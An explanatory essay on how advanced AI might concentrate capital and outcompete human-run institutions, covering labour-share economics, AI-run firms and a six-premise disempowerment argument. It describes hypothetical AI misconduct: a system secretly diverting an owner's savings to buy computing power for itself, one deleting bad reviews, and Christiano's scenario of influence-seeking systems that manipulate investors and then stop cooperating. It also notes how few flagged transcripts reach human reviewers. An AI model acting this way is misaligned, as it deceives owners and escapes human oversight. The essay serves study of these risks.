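# Concentration of power through advanced AI: how AI systems could accumulate capital and outcompete human institutions

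## What the argument says and the terms it uses

People could lose control of the economy to AI systems, or to a few owners of AI systems, without a war, a coup or even a broken law. If machines can do nearly all paid work, including running companies, most income goes to the machines' owners and hardly any to workers. Companies run by AI may outgrow those run by people. Wealth then builds up wherever returns and reinvestment are highest, and a growing share of it may serve purposes that no person chose. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers have studied different parts of this argument, several of which are disputed.

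### Terms

Most of the terms come from ordinary economics. *Capital* means everything productive other than human work, together with the money that buys it. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of the chair and scissors in a barber shop. Factories, chips, software and land are also capital.

The *labour share* is the part of total income that goes to workers, and the *capital share* is the part that goes to owners. Suppose the shop earns $200,000 a year after paying for supplies, and the barbers' wages come to $130,000. The labour share is then 65% and the capital share 35%. Trammell puts the historical capital share in the developed world at between 20 and 40%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share in US businesses outside farming at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026,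 the lowest since the series began in 1947. The other 47% is not all profit, because the Bureau measures wages against gross output, which also has to cover worn-out equipment and taxes on production. If the argument were right, we would expect to see a record low early on, but many things besides AI can lower the labour share, and 53% is still far above the near-zero share described in the argument.

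After paying wages, the shop's owner has $70,000. If the owner spends $20,000 of that on new chairs and a boiler repair, the remaining $50,000 is *surplus*, the output left over after the costs of running and maintaining production. The surplus is human-directed when people decide how to spend or invest it, whether the owner opens a second shop or takes a long holiday.

An *AI-run firm* is a company in which AI systems make the management decisions, whoever owns it. A barber shop becomes one when AI sets the prices, hires the barbers and picks the site of the next branch, even if people still cut the hair. An AI-run firm does not have to start as a human-run one. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a theoretical model of how people and AI agents sort themselves into companies. It starts from the observation that earlier machines had to operate inside human firms, whereas AI agents can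 coordinate with one another and form their own organisations.

*AI-held capital* is capital that an AI system directs toward ends no person chose, whether or not the system legally owns it. If the barber shop's owner is saving for a second branch and the managing system secretly spends the savings on more computing power for itself, the money has become AI-held, even though the account is still in the owner's name. A pension fund that an AI system trades faithfully for its members is not AI-held, even if the members understand little about the trades. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses companies built around AI agents, which it calls A-corps. It expects successful A-corps to accumulate resources, and it allows that an AI's private goal might diverge from the goal of the company's human owner. The owner would not be inclined to let the company's assets serve the AI's aims,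 the paper notes, but this limits the AI only if the owner can tell how the assets are being used.

*Alignment* means that an AI system pursues what the people it acts for want. For example, a misaligned system asked to keep customers happy might delete bad reviews instead of shortening the queue.

### The six premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Machines become able to do nearly all work, so nearly all income goes to capital.
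2. Competition favours firms that AI systems manage over firms that people manage.
3. Wealth then goes to whoever reinvests most of it at the highest return.
4. Part of the capital comes under the control of AI systems, in law or in practice.
5. AI systems use that capital for ends people did not choose.
6. Governments do not reverse the process.

Therefore people lose control of the economy. If the loss is lasting and extends to the running of the state, it is usually called *disempowerment*.

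Premises 4 to 6 alone would show only that some capital slips out of human direction, which might be a problem about the size of ordinary fraud. Premises 1 to 3 explain how the problem could become much larger. While human work still earns much of the income, workers control a large stream of money that machines did not produce, which limits how much an investment system can divert. Once nearly all income comes from capital and differences in reinvestment compound each year, a small amount of diverted capital can grow into a large amount.

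Premise 5 concerns alignment. If AI systems reliably pursue what their owners want, they could manage every firm on Earth and humans would still direct the surplus, though perhaps very few of them. Premise 6 is political. *How to Count AIs* replies briefly that people will keep the power to vote, to elect representatives and to regulate AI. That is true under current law, but the premise is about whether governments would use those powers soon enough and effectively enough.

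Premise 4 does not require an AI system to deceive anyone. People may hand over control because they think the system will decide better. In November 2026, Mills (2026) described a debate among AI leaders over whether humans should willingly step aside, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, answered that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) interpreted his answer as separating the question of whether machines should govern people from the question of whether people should let machines do more work and make more decisions on their own. If the six premises hold, these questions are harder to separate than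 they seem, because a society could refuse to let machines govern and still lose control by letting them run its businesses.

### Three end states

Discussions of this subject often run together three outcomes that differ in who owns the capital and who decides its use.

**A few people own nearly everything.** This outcome requires only premises 1 and 3 and a government that does not redistribute, and Trammell expects it under those conditions. Amodei has also warned of it. According to Fortune (2026), an essay he published in January 2026 described "personal fortunes well into the trillions" for a powerful few, who would also have outsize political influence. Amodei and Anthropic's six other founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which would disperse the money but let the same seven people choose who receives it. The AI systems in this outcome may be perfectly aligned with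 their owners, so solving alignment would not prevent it. Solving alignment might even make it easier, since an owner of aligned systems can manage without the cooperation of many employees.

**People own companies in name while AI systems make the decisions.** The AI researcher Paul Christiano described this scenario in the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Investors still "own" shares of increasingly profitable corporations and try to use the profits to change the world. Eventually they have no real effect, because the advisers around them manipulate them into thinking they have had one. This happens because training and competition both reward what is easy to measure, and wealth on paper is much easier to measure than effective control over resources. Ownership statistics would therefore look healthy even as people lost control. Redistribution would not help either, because the same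 systems would go on making the same decisions even if a government divided all the shares in the world equally among its citizens.

**AI systems own the firms.** *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a blog post by Scott Alexander, illustrates this with a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, everyone involved has a human purpose. The inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement and the customer needs a car to drive a child to football. The firm then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software, each time because it is more profitable. Next, an investment fund controlled by an algorithm takes over the ownership. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials between other automated firms, instead of into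 cars for people. If the same thing happens everywhere, the economy can keep building mines and factories, and growing by every usual measure, even though no person owns the firms or buys what they make.

Alexander acknowledged the objection that the chain of ownership ought to end in human "stockholders of last resort", however many companies own other companies, because people had to put up the money for the first one. A similar objection applies to demand. A firm that turns steel into mining robots and a firm that turns mining robots into steel could trade with each other forever, but nobody has a reason to finance such a loop, so it would have to form by accident. Alexander saw two gaps in these objections. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer departs slightly from what the next one needs, the total departure could be large. And a rich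 person might endow an AI-run charity with a fixed purpose, though its influence would be only as great as its share of the money. Alexander also thought the scenario unlikely, because superintelligence would probably arrive in a laboratory before anyone built an economy around it.

The objection is a good one against the idea that legal title will gradually move away from people by itself. It is much weaker against the idea that people could remain owners in name only, with the chain of title still ending in them but giving them no say.

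### Where the argument came from

Christiano set out the core of the reasoning in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), five years before *What failure looks like*. He began by observing that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on the world today. This is not what we would expect from a simple model in which whoever controls today's resources also controls the resources they produce tomorrow. In that model, those who spend lose ground to those who reinvest, until the most patient hold nearly everything and the distribution stops changing.

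Christiano framed this in terms of values instead of owners. A value "controls" a resource when the resource is used to serve that value, and a person or an organisation is a bundle of values that may conflict. With this framing, the model can cover machines whether or not they can own anything.

Christiano called the model "empirically untenable" and traced most of its failure to the fact that the world's most important resources are people, and no one can control future generations, however much of the world they control now. Four limits on lasting wealth follow from this, and Christiano argued that machine intelligence could remove each of them.

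| Limit | While people do the work | Once machines do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance of values | Each generation shapes the next one's values only loosely, and individuals change over their lives. | Owners can probably, in time, set the values of their machines directly, and machines can set those of their successors. |
| Wages | A holder of 1% of capital collects about 0.3% of world output, because most output goes to wages. | The same holder owns about 1% of the machine workers too, and collects what they earn. |
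| Redistribution | Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes. | Machines may gain political representation, and could then protect the values they share with their owners. |
| Death | Owners die, and successors never quite share their aims. | A machine manager can share its predecessor's values exactly and, with its copies, serve indefinitely. |

The arguments for these changes are not equally strong. The change in wages follows almost directly from premise 1. The change in redistribution requires states to give machines a political voice, which Christiano thought likely "at least in some states"; without it, human voters could go on taxing capital. Christiano also answered the objection that luck is a fifth limit because windfalls and accidents reshuffle fortunes. He argued that a loss nobody recovers only slows growth, while a loss that somebody else picks up raises the reward for looking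 out for windfalls. Owners of capital can buy machines to do that. Owners who spread their holdings widely would keep their share.

The essay concluded that the arrival of machine intelligence might bring "a substantial crystallization of influence", in which the distribution of wealth around that time would persist for very long afterwards. Christiano called this plausible "though very far from certain".

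The outcome then depends on the claim about values. If owners can set the values of their machines, the unequal distribution of wealth among people becomes entrenched. If they cannot, the machines' values persist instead, whatever they are. Christiano was most troubled by the possibility that, during the transition, influence might shift largely to machines with values alien to people and then stay with them.

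Christiano took the word "whimper" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts the ways humanity could lose its future into four kinds, two of which are bangs and whimpers. A "bang" is extinction in a relatively sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation evolves gradually but irrevocably towards a state in which the things people value have disappeared or survive only to a tiny degree. Christiano uses the word for a transfer of influence to machines that permanently narrows humanity's prospects without any particular catastrophe.

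A sudden takeover by force is a different scenario and needs different evidence. It would be unmistakable, and it requires AI systems that can defeat or disable states. The whimper requires only that many profitable and mostly lawful decisions have effects in the same direction. *What failure looks like* suggests that there may be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they would be getting richer for a while, and partly because the early stages would resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast with abrupt takeover.

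The two can also be stages of one process. In the second half of *What failure looks like*, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Early on, they gain it by earning money for themselves and their owners, giving sensible advice and looking harmless. Then a war or a serious cyberattack occurs when society can no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. If that account is right, the slow accumulation of capital and trust makes the sudden break possible, and the six premises describe how the danger builds up before AI systems use force.

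## What happens to wages when machines can do all the work

Under Premise 1, machines become able to do nearly all work, so nearly all income goes to capital. The claim about income doesn't follow from the claim about machines alone. Machines have been taking over jobs for two centuries, and American workers still receive about half of the economy's income. Whether they keep that share depends mostly on how easily capital can replace labour, and partly on what people choose to buy once most things are cheap.

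### How substitution divides income

Economists describe production with a formula that turns an amount of capital, K, and an amount of labour, L, into output, Y. A standard one is

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on capital, and ρ (rho) sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 20% more machines per worker when σ is 2, but only about 5% more when σ is 0.5.

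To find capital's share, suppose markets are competitive, so that each unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output. Differentiating the formula gives that amount as aK^(ρ−1)Y^(1−ρ). Multiplying by K gives the total income of capital, and dividing by Y turns it into a share:

capital share = aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and K^ρ shrinks as K grows, so adding capital lowers capital's share. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive and adding capital raises its share. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes Y = K^a L^(1−a), and capital's share stays equal to a, no matter how much capital there is.

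Suppose a = 0.3 and K grows from 1 to 100 while the number of workers, L, stays at 1. At the start, output is 1, capital's share is 30% and the wage is 0.70, whatever the value of σ. By the time K reaches 100, these figures differ greatly depending on σ.

| Elasticity σ | Output at K = 100 | Capital share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4% | 1.42 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 30% | 2.79 |
| 2 | 13.7 | 81% | 2.59 |
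| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 30.7 | 98% | 0.70 |

With σ at 0.5, extra capital adds little to output without more labor, much as a hundred pairs of scissors are of little use to a single barber. Capital's owners hold a hundred times as much as before, yet their total income falls from 0.30 to 0.006. With σ at 2, the extra capital can do part of the work of labor, so it remains valuable, and its owners receive 81% of a much larger output.

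### Why wages can rise while labour's share falls

In the σ = 2 row, workers' share of income drops from 70% to 19%, but output is almost fourteen times larger, so the wage rises 3.7-fold. In the σ = 0.5 row, workers keep more than 99% of all income, but their pay only doubles. Judged by living standards alone, workers do better in the economy where capital takes most of the income. Their share still matters because it determines how much of the economy's money they control.

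In the bottom row, output grows thirtyfold and the wage does not move. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes full automation with the formula Y = A·F(K, L + M), where Y is output, A is technology, K is capital, L is labor, and M is the number of machines that can do whatever workers do. Labor and these machines affect output only through their sum, so an employer has no reason to pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. If a machine bookkeeper costs $20,000 a year to rent and run, a human bookkeeper of equal skill can earn about $20,000. If the machine's price drops to $5,000, the wage drops too, even if the firm's profits are soaring and nobody can live on $5,000.

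Wages could rise before they fall steeply, giving no warning of the fall. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models work as tasks that need different amounts of computing power, with machines taking over the easiest first. At first automation raises wages, because machines increase output while people remain scarce in the tasks that are left. Past a threshold, labour and capital become interchangeable at the margin, and wages fall steeply to what capital earns.

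Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a milder conclusion from a similar model. There too, a worker ends up earning at most the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. But Restrepo also proves that workers as a group cannot earn less than they did before AI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce as before and earn the old wage. The proof assumes that only labour and computing power are scarce, a limitation Restrepo acknowledges, and it compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power. Real workers owe much of their pay to the land, buildings and energy they work with, and the owners of data centres could outbid the zone for these resources. Restrepo expects AI to make land and energy more plentiful as well, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

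Wages could even fall below the cost of the machine. In the 2026 podcast *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel suggested that firms will organise production around AI systems that work thousands of times faster than people. A human worker would then not be worth hiring even at a low wage, because they would slow down everything else. The general worry is two centuries old. Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, recounts how the economist David Ricardo dismissed fears about machinery in 1819 but had decided by 1821 that it could lower wages even while total output rose.

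### Piketty, the past and full automation

Whether σ exceeds 1 was already central to the dispute over the economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation unless governments redistribute or shocks such as wars intervene, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Their growing capital brings them a growing share of income only if σ exceeds 1. In December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty's account did not hold in the past but probably will in the future.

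Their case that capital has not easily replaced labour in the past is strong. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports this at least for the United States. In countries with more capital per worker, capital tends to earn a smaller share of income. Inventors mostly look for ways to save labour, which makes sense only if a shortage of labour limits production. By contrast, in an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better. The division of income between capital and labour also stayed roughly constant for centuries, much as spending on left shoes keeps pace with spending on right ones.

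Piketty's main evidence against capital and labour being complements came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century. Both had less capital relative to output than before or since. If capital and labour were complements, capital's share of income should have risen, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel point out that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite work that found the pattern reverses when housing is excluded and the data are corrected for depreciation and prices.

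We can infer much less about the future from these estimates, because they measure how well hammers, looms and computers replaced people who still had to operate them. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which every good and service, or a close substitute for it, could be made without people, and capital is abundant. An extra robot would then be useful without an extra worker, so there is no obvious reason for its value to fall quickly as robots multiply. This argument about what a technology would do has no data behind it yet, and their conclusions about saving, inheritance and taxes depend on it.

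### How capital could drive growth alone

As long as the number of workers limits production, each extra machine adds less output than the last, and growth from investment alone eventually stops. In the σ = 0.5 row of the example, a hundredfold increase in capital raised output by only 42%. Rich countries have kept growing because new technology made each worker more productive.

Machines that can do every job can also build machines, which removes the limit. Let b be the number of robots that one robot can build in a year, s the fraction of robot time that goes into building and δ the fraction of robots that wear out each year. The stock of robots then grows at

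growth rate = s·b − δ

If a robot working full time can build half a robot a year, robots spend 40% of their time building, and 10% of them wear out each year, the number of robots grows by 10% a year with no additional workers. In an economy limited by labour, a single invention brings a one-time gain, but here an invention that lets robots build other robots faster raises the growth rate permanently. Trammell and Patel take the steady growth of past centuries as further evidence that no economy has reached this state.

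Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated how fast such an economy might grow. They combined the price of computer chips with a guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and calculated that an AI system that does one worker's job would cost about $15,000. At that price, output would grow by more than 30% a year if society saved more than about a fifth of its income, as Western countries have done. The calculation assumes that chips stop improving and that the AI systems are no better than an average American worker. Erdil and Besiroglu thought there was about an even chance that widespread automation, followed by such growth, would happen by 2100, but warned that the models had never been tried on anything like it.

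Software that can do all the work still needs enough computers to run it. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income cannot exceed the computing power of human brains divided by the total for brains and computers together. Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and one brain at 10^16 or more, so eight billion brains come to at least 8 × 10^25. Computing power would have to grow about 80,000-fold to lower this ceiling to 50%. Erdil and Besiroglu's lower figure for the brain reduces that to 8,000-fold. Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to match a brain, and wages in particular jobs could collapse much earlier, but on these numbers labour's share could stay high for years after machines became able to do everything.

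### Whether capital's share would reach 100%

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may push σ above 1 and that capital's share would then rise, but argues that it need not rise to nearly 100%. Unless machines replace workers perfectly, a share that high requires capital to keep growing relative to labour without end. People keep adding capital only while its return covers depreciation and the reward savers require for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5% a year. If the return on one more machine ever drops below this minimum, accumulation stops, and capital's share might settle at 60, 70 or 80%.

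In the worked example, the outcome depends on which of two ordinary depreciation rates applies. With σ = 2, the return on capital, interpreted as an annual rate, falls from 30% to 11% as K grows to 100, and it never falls below 9%. If savers want 3% and machines lose 5% of their value a year, accumulation continues as long as capital returns more than 8%. It always does, so capital's share climbs towards 100%. If machines lose 10% a year, the required return is 13%, so accumulation stops when K reaches about 28 and capital's share stays at 69%.

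AI could make the required return much higher, because fast progress quickly makes equipment obsolete. Albrecht considers it plausible that the most advanced AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year. The return would then have to stay above 33% forever.

This objection is weaker than it sounds, because equipment becomes obsolete when the same money buys something better, so the stock of useful machinery can keep growing while investors write off old units. Technological progress also raises the return on capital. If it doubled the output from any given capital and labour, the lowest possible return in the example would double from 9% to 18%, above the 13% hurdle. Still, Albrecht is right that σ above 1 does not by itself mean that nearly all income goes to capital. An economy in which workers earn 31% of income would be very unequal by today's standards, but people who do not own the machines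 would still receive a large amount of money.

### Whether human work would stay scarce

All the formulas so far treat output as a single product, but people buy many different things, which raises the most serious objection to premise 1. When some goods become cheaper, spending can shift towards those that have not, a tendency economists call the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. If machine-made goods become a hundred times cheaper and people buy only ten times as many, spending on them falls by nine-tenths. People then spend the difference elsewhere, perhaps on work that only people can do.

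This has happened repeatedly. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900 and under 2% are now, because food became cheap and people can eat only so much. More recently, Patel noted on his podcast that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, according to the economist Chad Jones.

Some work may stay out of reach of machines however capable they become, because the person is part of what the customer is buying. A concert by human musicians is an example. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, shows that even a weak taste for such things could be enough. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

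u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so this person could live well without any human services. Prices follow the satisfaction that one more unit brings, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human services. Hold L at 1. When K is also 1, labour receives 9% of spending. When K is 5, it receives 52%, and when K is 10, 99%. By then one more machine-made good is worth almost nothing, while one more concert is worth as much as ever.

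Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks such work is far more common than the example of musicians suggests. Imas's *What will be scarce?* includes teachers, nurses, therapists and hospitality workers, whose attention and presence are part of the service. Even in a job that is mostly automatable, some tasks may stay with people. Machines could do a doctor's paperwork while patients still pay for a person to deliver the diagnosis and offer support. Starbucks, which could automate coffee-making more easily than most firms, tried running its cafés with fewer staff, decided this was a mistake and is hiring more baristas per shop.

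Rising incomes should strengthen the effect. American households in the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, and the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, and an AI-generated print 21% more, which suggests that people see AI work as inherently reproducible. But the experiment measured a taste for exclusivity in a market where the maker's identity already matters, so it is weak evidence about what patients would pay for a human nurse.

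Trammell argues in the Forethought essay that this objection will probably fail, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, singers' share of spending is still close to zero, because people invented other things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today because rivals kept developing new drinks, even though its maker can restrict supply as it likes. AI systems would speed up the invention of new products, and making most of them would not require people.

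Time also limits demand for human work. People who attend a human performance give up an hour of something else, and as the alternatives improve, they may turn down human services even when they are free. Some wants are also never satisfied. Armies, lawyers and advertisers want more than their rivals have, and a person who wants to live longer or to fund a cause without limit can always use more capital. Trammell concludes that a taste for human work will slow the decline of labour's share of income but will not reverse it.

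Imas and Trammell disagree less than they first appear to, because Imas claims only that labour's share will remain substantial and that many jobs will survive, not that the share will hold at its present level. Both rely on a study by the economist Joachim Hubmer, which found that richer American households spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share fell anyway because technology kept creating new uses for capital. The outcome depends on which of these forces is stronger when machines do the inventing. Imas said in the podcast that economists lack the data to predict this, since nobody has systematically measured how much more people would pay to keep a human in each kind of job.

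Trammell's argument seems stronger over the very long run, partly because a taste for human service supports wages only in proportion to the money held by people who have it. If most wealth belongs to people who would rather build data centres than hire tutors, their preferences determine labour's share of income. And if AI systems come to decide how capital is used, as premises 4 and 5 suppose, they might not spend any of it on human baristas or tutors.

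### How much paid work machines do now

The most direct measure of AI's ability to replace paid work is the Remote Labor Index, developed by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The index contains 240 real projects from 358 freelancers, worth an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and count the projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

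When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a 15.8% success rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.3% for Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the best rate thirteen months earlier.

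The index covers only work that a freelancer can do remotely on a computer. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, add that its projects are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI can do a whole profession. Nor does a 41.3% success rate mean that 41.3% of freelancers' income will go to machines. Cheap automation of the easy projects can raise the price of the hard ones, as long as the hard ones still need people and clients want both kinds of work. That protection may not last, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages can fall steeply before machines can do every task.

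Imas said in the podcast that the research he had followed, including work by the Budget Lab at Yale, had so far found almost no effect on employment across the economy, and at most slightly slower hiring of junior software developers.

Labour's share of US income has reached record lows on two measures. For businesses outside farming, it fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. On a Commerce Department measure that covers the whole economy, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which less than half of American income went to workers, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

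AI is unlikely to have caused most of the decline. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the Bureau's figure at 63.9% in early 2000, and a chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows it mostly between 54 and 57% since 2010. Well over half of the fall therefore came before AI systems could do much paid work. The Federal Reserve official Michael Barr also dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Imas mentioned research suggesting that there has been no long-run fall at all under constant accounting rules.

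A clearer sign of full automation would be a product that needs no paid work anywhere in its supply chain, from the mine to the shop. Trammell said in the podcast that capital's share of the value of computers and electronics, which might seem the likeliest candidates, is only about 50% and has been stable. This share accounts for the labour that goes into their parts and into the machines that make them.

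## Why companies run by AI might outcompete companies run by people

Premise 2 is that a firm run by AI would have lower costs or move faster than one managed by people, and would take its customers. This could come true long before machines do all the work, because an AI-run firm can still employ people to drive vans and stack shelves. AI managers that were only about as competent as human ones would still have several advantages because they are software.

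### Managers that a company can copy

In the essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, developed with Erdil and Besiroglu, Patel argues that companies run by AI could outcompete those run by people because they can copy their best managers. A chain with forty regions and one brilliant regional manager has to use less capable managers in the other thirty-nine. If the manager is an AI system, the chain can run forty copies and pay only for the computing power. It can also afford much more training. Spending $100 million to train one manager would be absurd, but spread over 10,000 copies it comes to $10,000 each. Patel gives the example of Google, where the chief executive cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers and take part in every product plan and every negotiation.

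Copies could also pool what they learn. People pass on knowledge by talking, writing reports and training newcomers for years, and much of it gets lost. Patel imagines a central system that sends out specialised copies and then absorbs what each has learned, either from summaries or through direct changes to its weights, the numbers that store a neural network's knowledge. If a copy in one city discovers that a supplier pads its invoices, the copies in every other city can check their own invoices the next day.

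Companies are bad at reproducing themselves, and Patel expects AI to change that too. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the descendants of one superbly run company have not taken over every industry. Branwen answered that companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people. The owner of a fully automated company could copy all of it, put the copies to work in new industries and invest more in the ones that did best.

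Patel is only "25% sure" that this picture is roughly right. The claim about copying is the firmest part, since AI developers already run many copies of the same model at once. How well copies could merge their experience is much more speculative. Copying helps AI-run firms as a group more than it helps any one of them. If every café chain can rent the same excellent AI manager, none gains an advantage over the others, though all may gain one over a chain run by people. Patel expects firms to compete instead on data and specialised knowledge that their rivals cannot get.

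### Loyal staff and larger firms

Employees want things that their company does not, such as a promotion, less work or a bigger budget for their own department. Companies therefore spend money on supervisors, audits and bonuses, and time on meetings in which departments argue for their own interests. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that these costs grow faster than the workforce and eventually stop companies from growing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can, would remove most of these costs. If every worker is an AI system aligned with the same chief executive, head office can ask a branch how much money it needs and get a true answer. Bostrom had made a similar point in the book *Superintelligence*, adding that rivals would find no disgruntled employees to poach or bribe.

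A simple formula shows how this could affect the size of firms. Suppose every worker, human or AI, produces the same amount, and a company with n workers has a yearly cost per worker of

average cost = F/n + c + kn

F stands for fixed costs such as research, which a larger workforce spreads more thinly, and c is what each worker costs directly. The last term is the cost of coordination, which adds k to the cost of every worker for each colleague the company takes on. The average cost is lowest where its derivative, −F/n² + k, equals zero, so the cheapest size is

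n = √(F/k)

If F is $100 million, c is $80,000 and k is $1, the cost per worker is lowest at 10,000 workers, where it is $100,000. If AI cuts k to one cent, the lowest cost per worker falls to $82,000, at 100,000 workers. A company run by people cannot match that at any size. An AI-run company that stayed at 10,000 workers would still get more than half of the saving, with a cost of $90,100 per worker.

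Because of the square root, halving k raises the best size by only 41%, and tenfold growth requires AI to remove 99% of coordination costs. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Dai's post, pointed out that some of these costs have nothing to do with loyalty. Shah had worked in large companies without being at odds with their aims, but had found their plans too large and complex to understand easily. Loyal AI staff would still have to communicate such a plan to one another. Dai replied that each division could run like a separate company, with a chief executive who stepped in only when two divisions could gain by working together. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were the bigger problem, though neither had measurements. If such conflicts make up 90% of k and AI removes them all, the best size grows about threefold.

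AI could lower F as well. A small firm that can rent an AI lawyer, accountant and designer by the hour needs fewer departments of its own. If F and k both fell a hundredfold, the best firm size would stay at 10,000 workers. AI-run firms would then be cheaper to run but no larger, and premise 2 requires only that they be cheaper.

Dai mentions another gain, from mergers between monopolies. Suppose one company makes all the motors for drones and another makes all the drones. A motor costs $20 to make, the other parts cost nothing, and the number of drones sold each day is 100 minus the price in dollars. If each company sets its own most profitable price, motors cost $60, drones cost $80, and customers buy 20 a day. The two companies together earn $1,200 a day. If they merge and stop charging each other a markup, their best price for a drone is $60, and they sell 40 a day and earn $1,600. Companies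 run by people can merge for this reason too, but the larger bureaucracy may cost them more than the extra $400. An AI-run company would have much less bureaucracy to pay for.

### How speed pushes people out

A company gains from fast AI only in the parts of its work that do not wait for people. If people do a fraction h of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

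1 / [h + (1 − h)/s]

Speeding up part of a process has a limited effect because the rest still takes as long as before. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose launching a product used to take 100 days, and people keep the steps that took five of those days, such as approving the budget and signing off the design. If AI does everything else almost instantly, the launch takes about five days, roughly 20 times faster than before. Better AI can't shorten it much further unless AI takes over those steps too.

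| How much faster AI works than people | Speed-up if people keep 5% of the steps | Speed-up if AI does everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 16.8 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 times | 1,000 times |

When AI is ten times faster than people, a company that keeps its human managers takes 45% longer to do the same work as one without them, which a cautious owner might accept. Once AI is a thousand times faster, the company with human managers takes 51 times as long. The pressure to remove people therefore grows as AI improves, even if they do their jobs as well as ever.

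Anthropic has already met a mild form of this problem. According to its *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 its AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. There was so much code that human review became a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it goes in. People also see very little of what the company's AI agents do. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check and send around 50 of them to human reviewers, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

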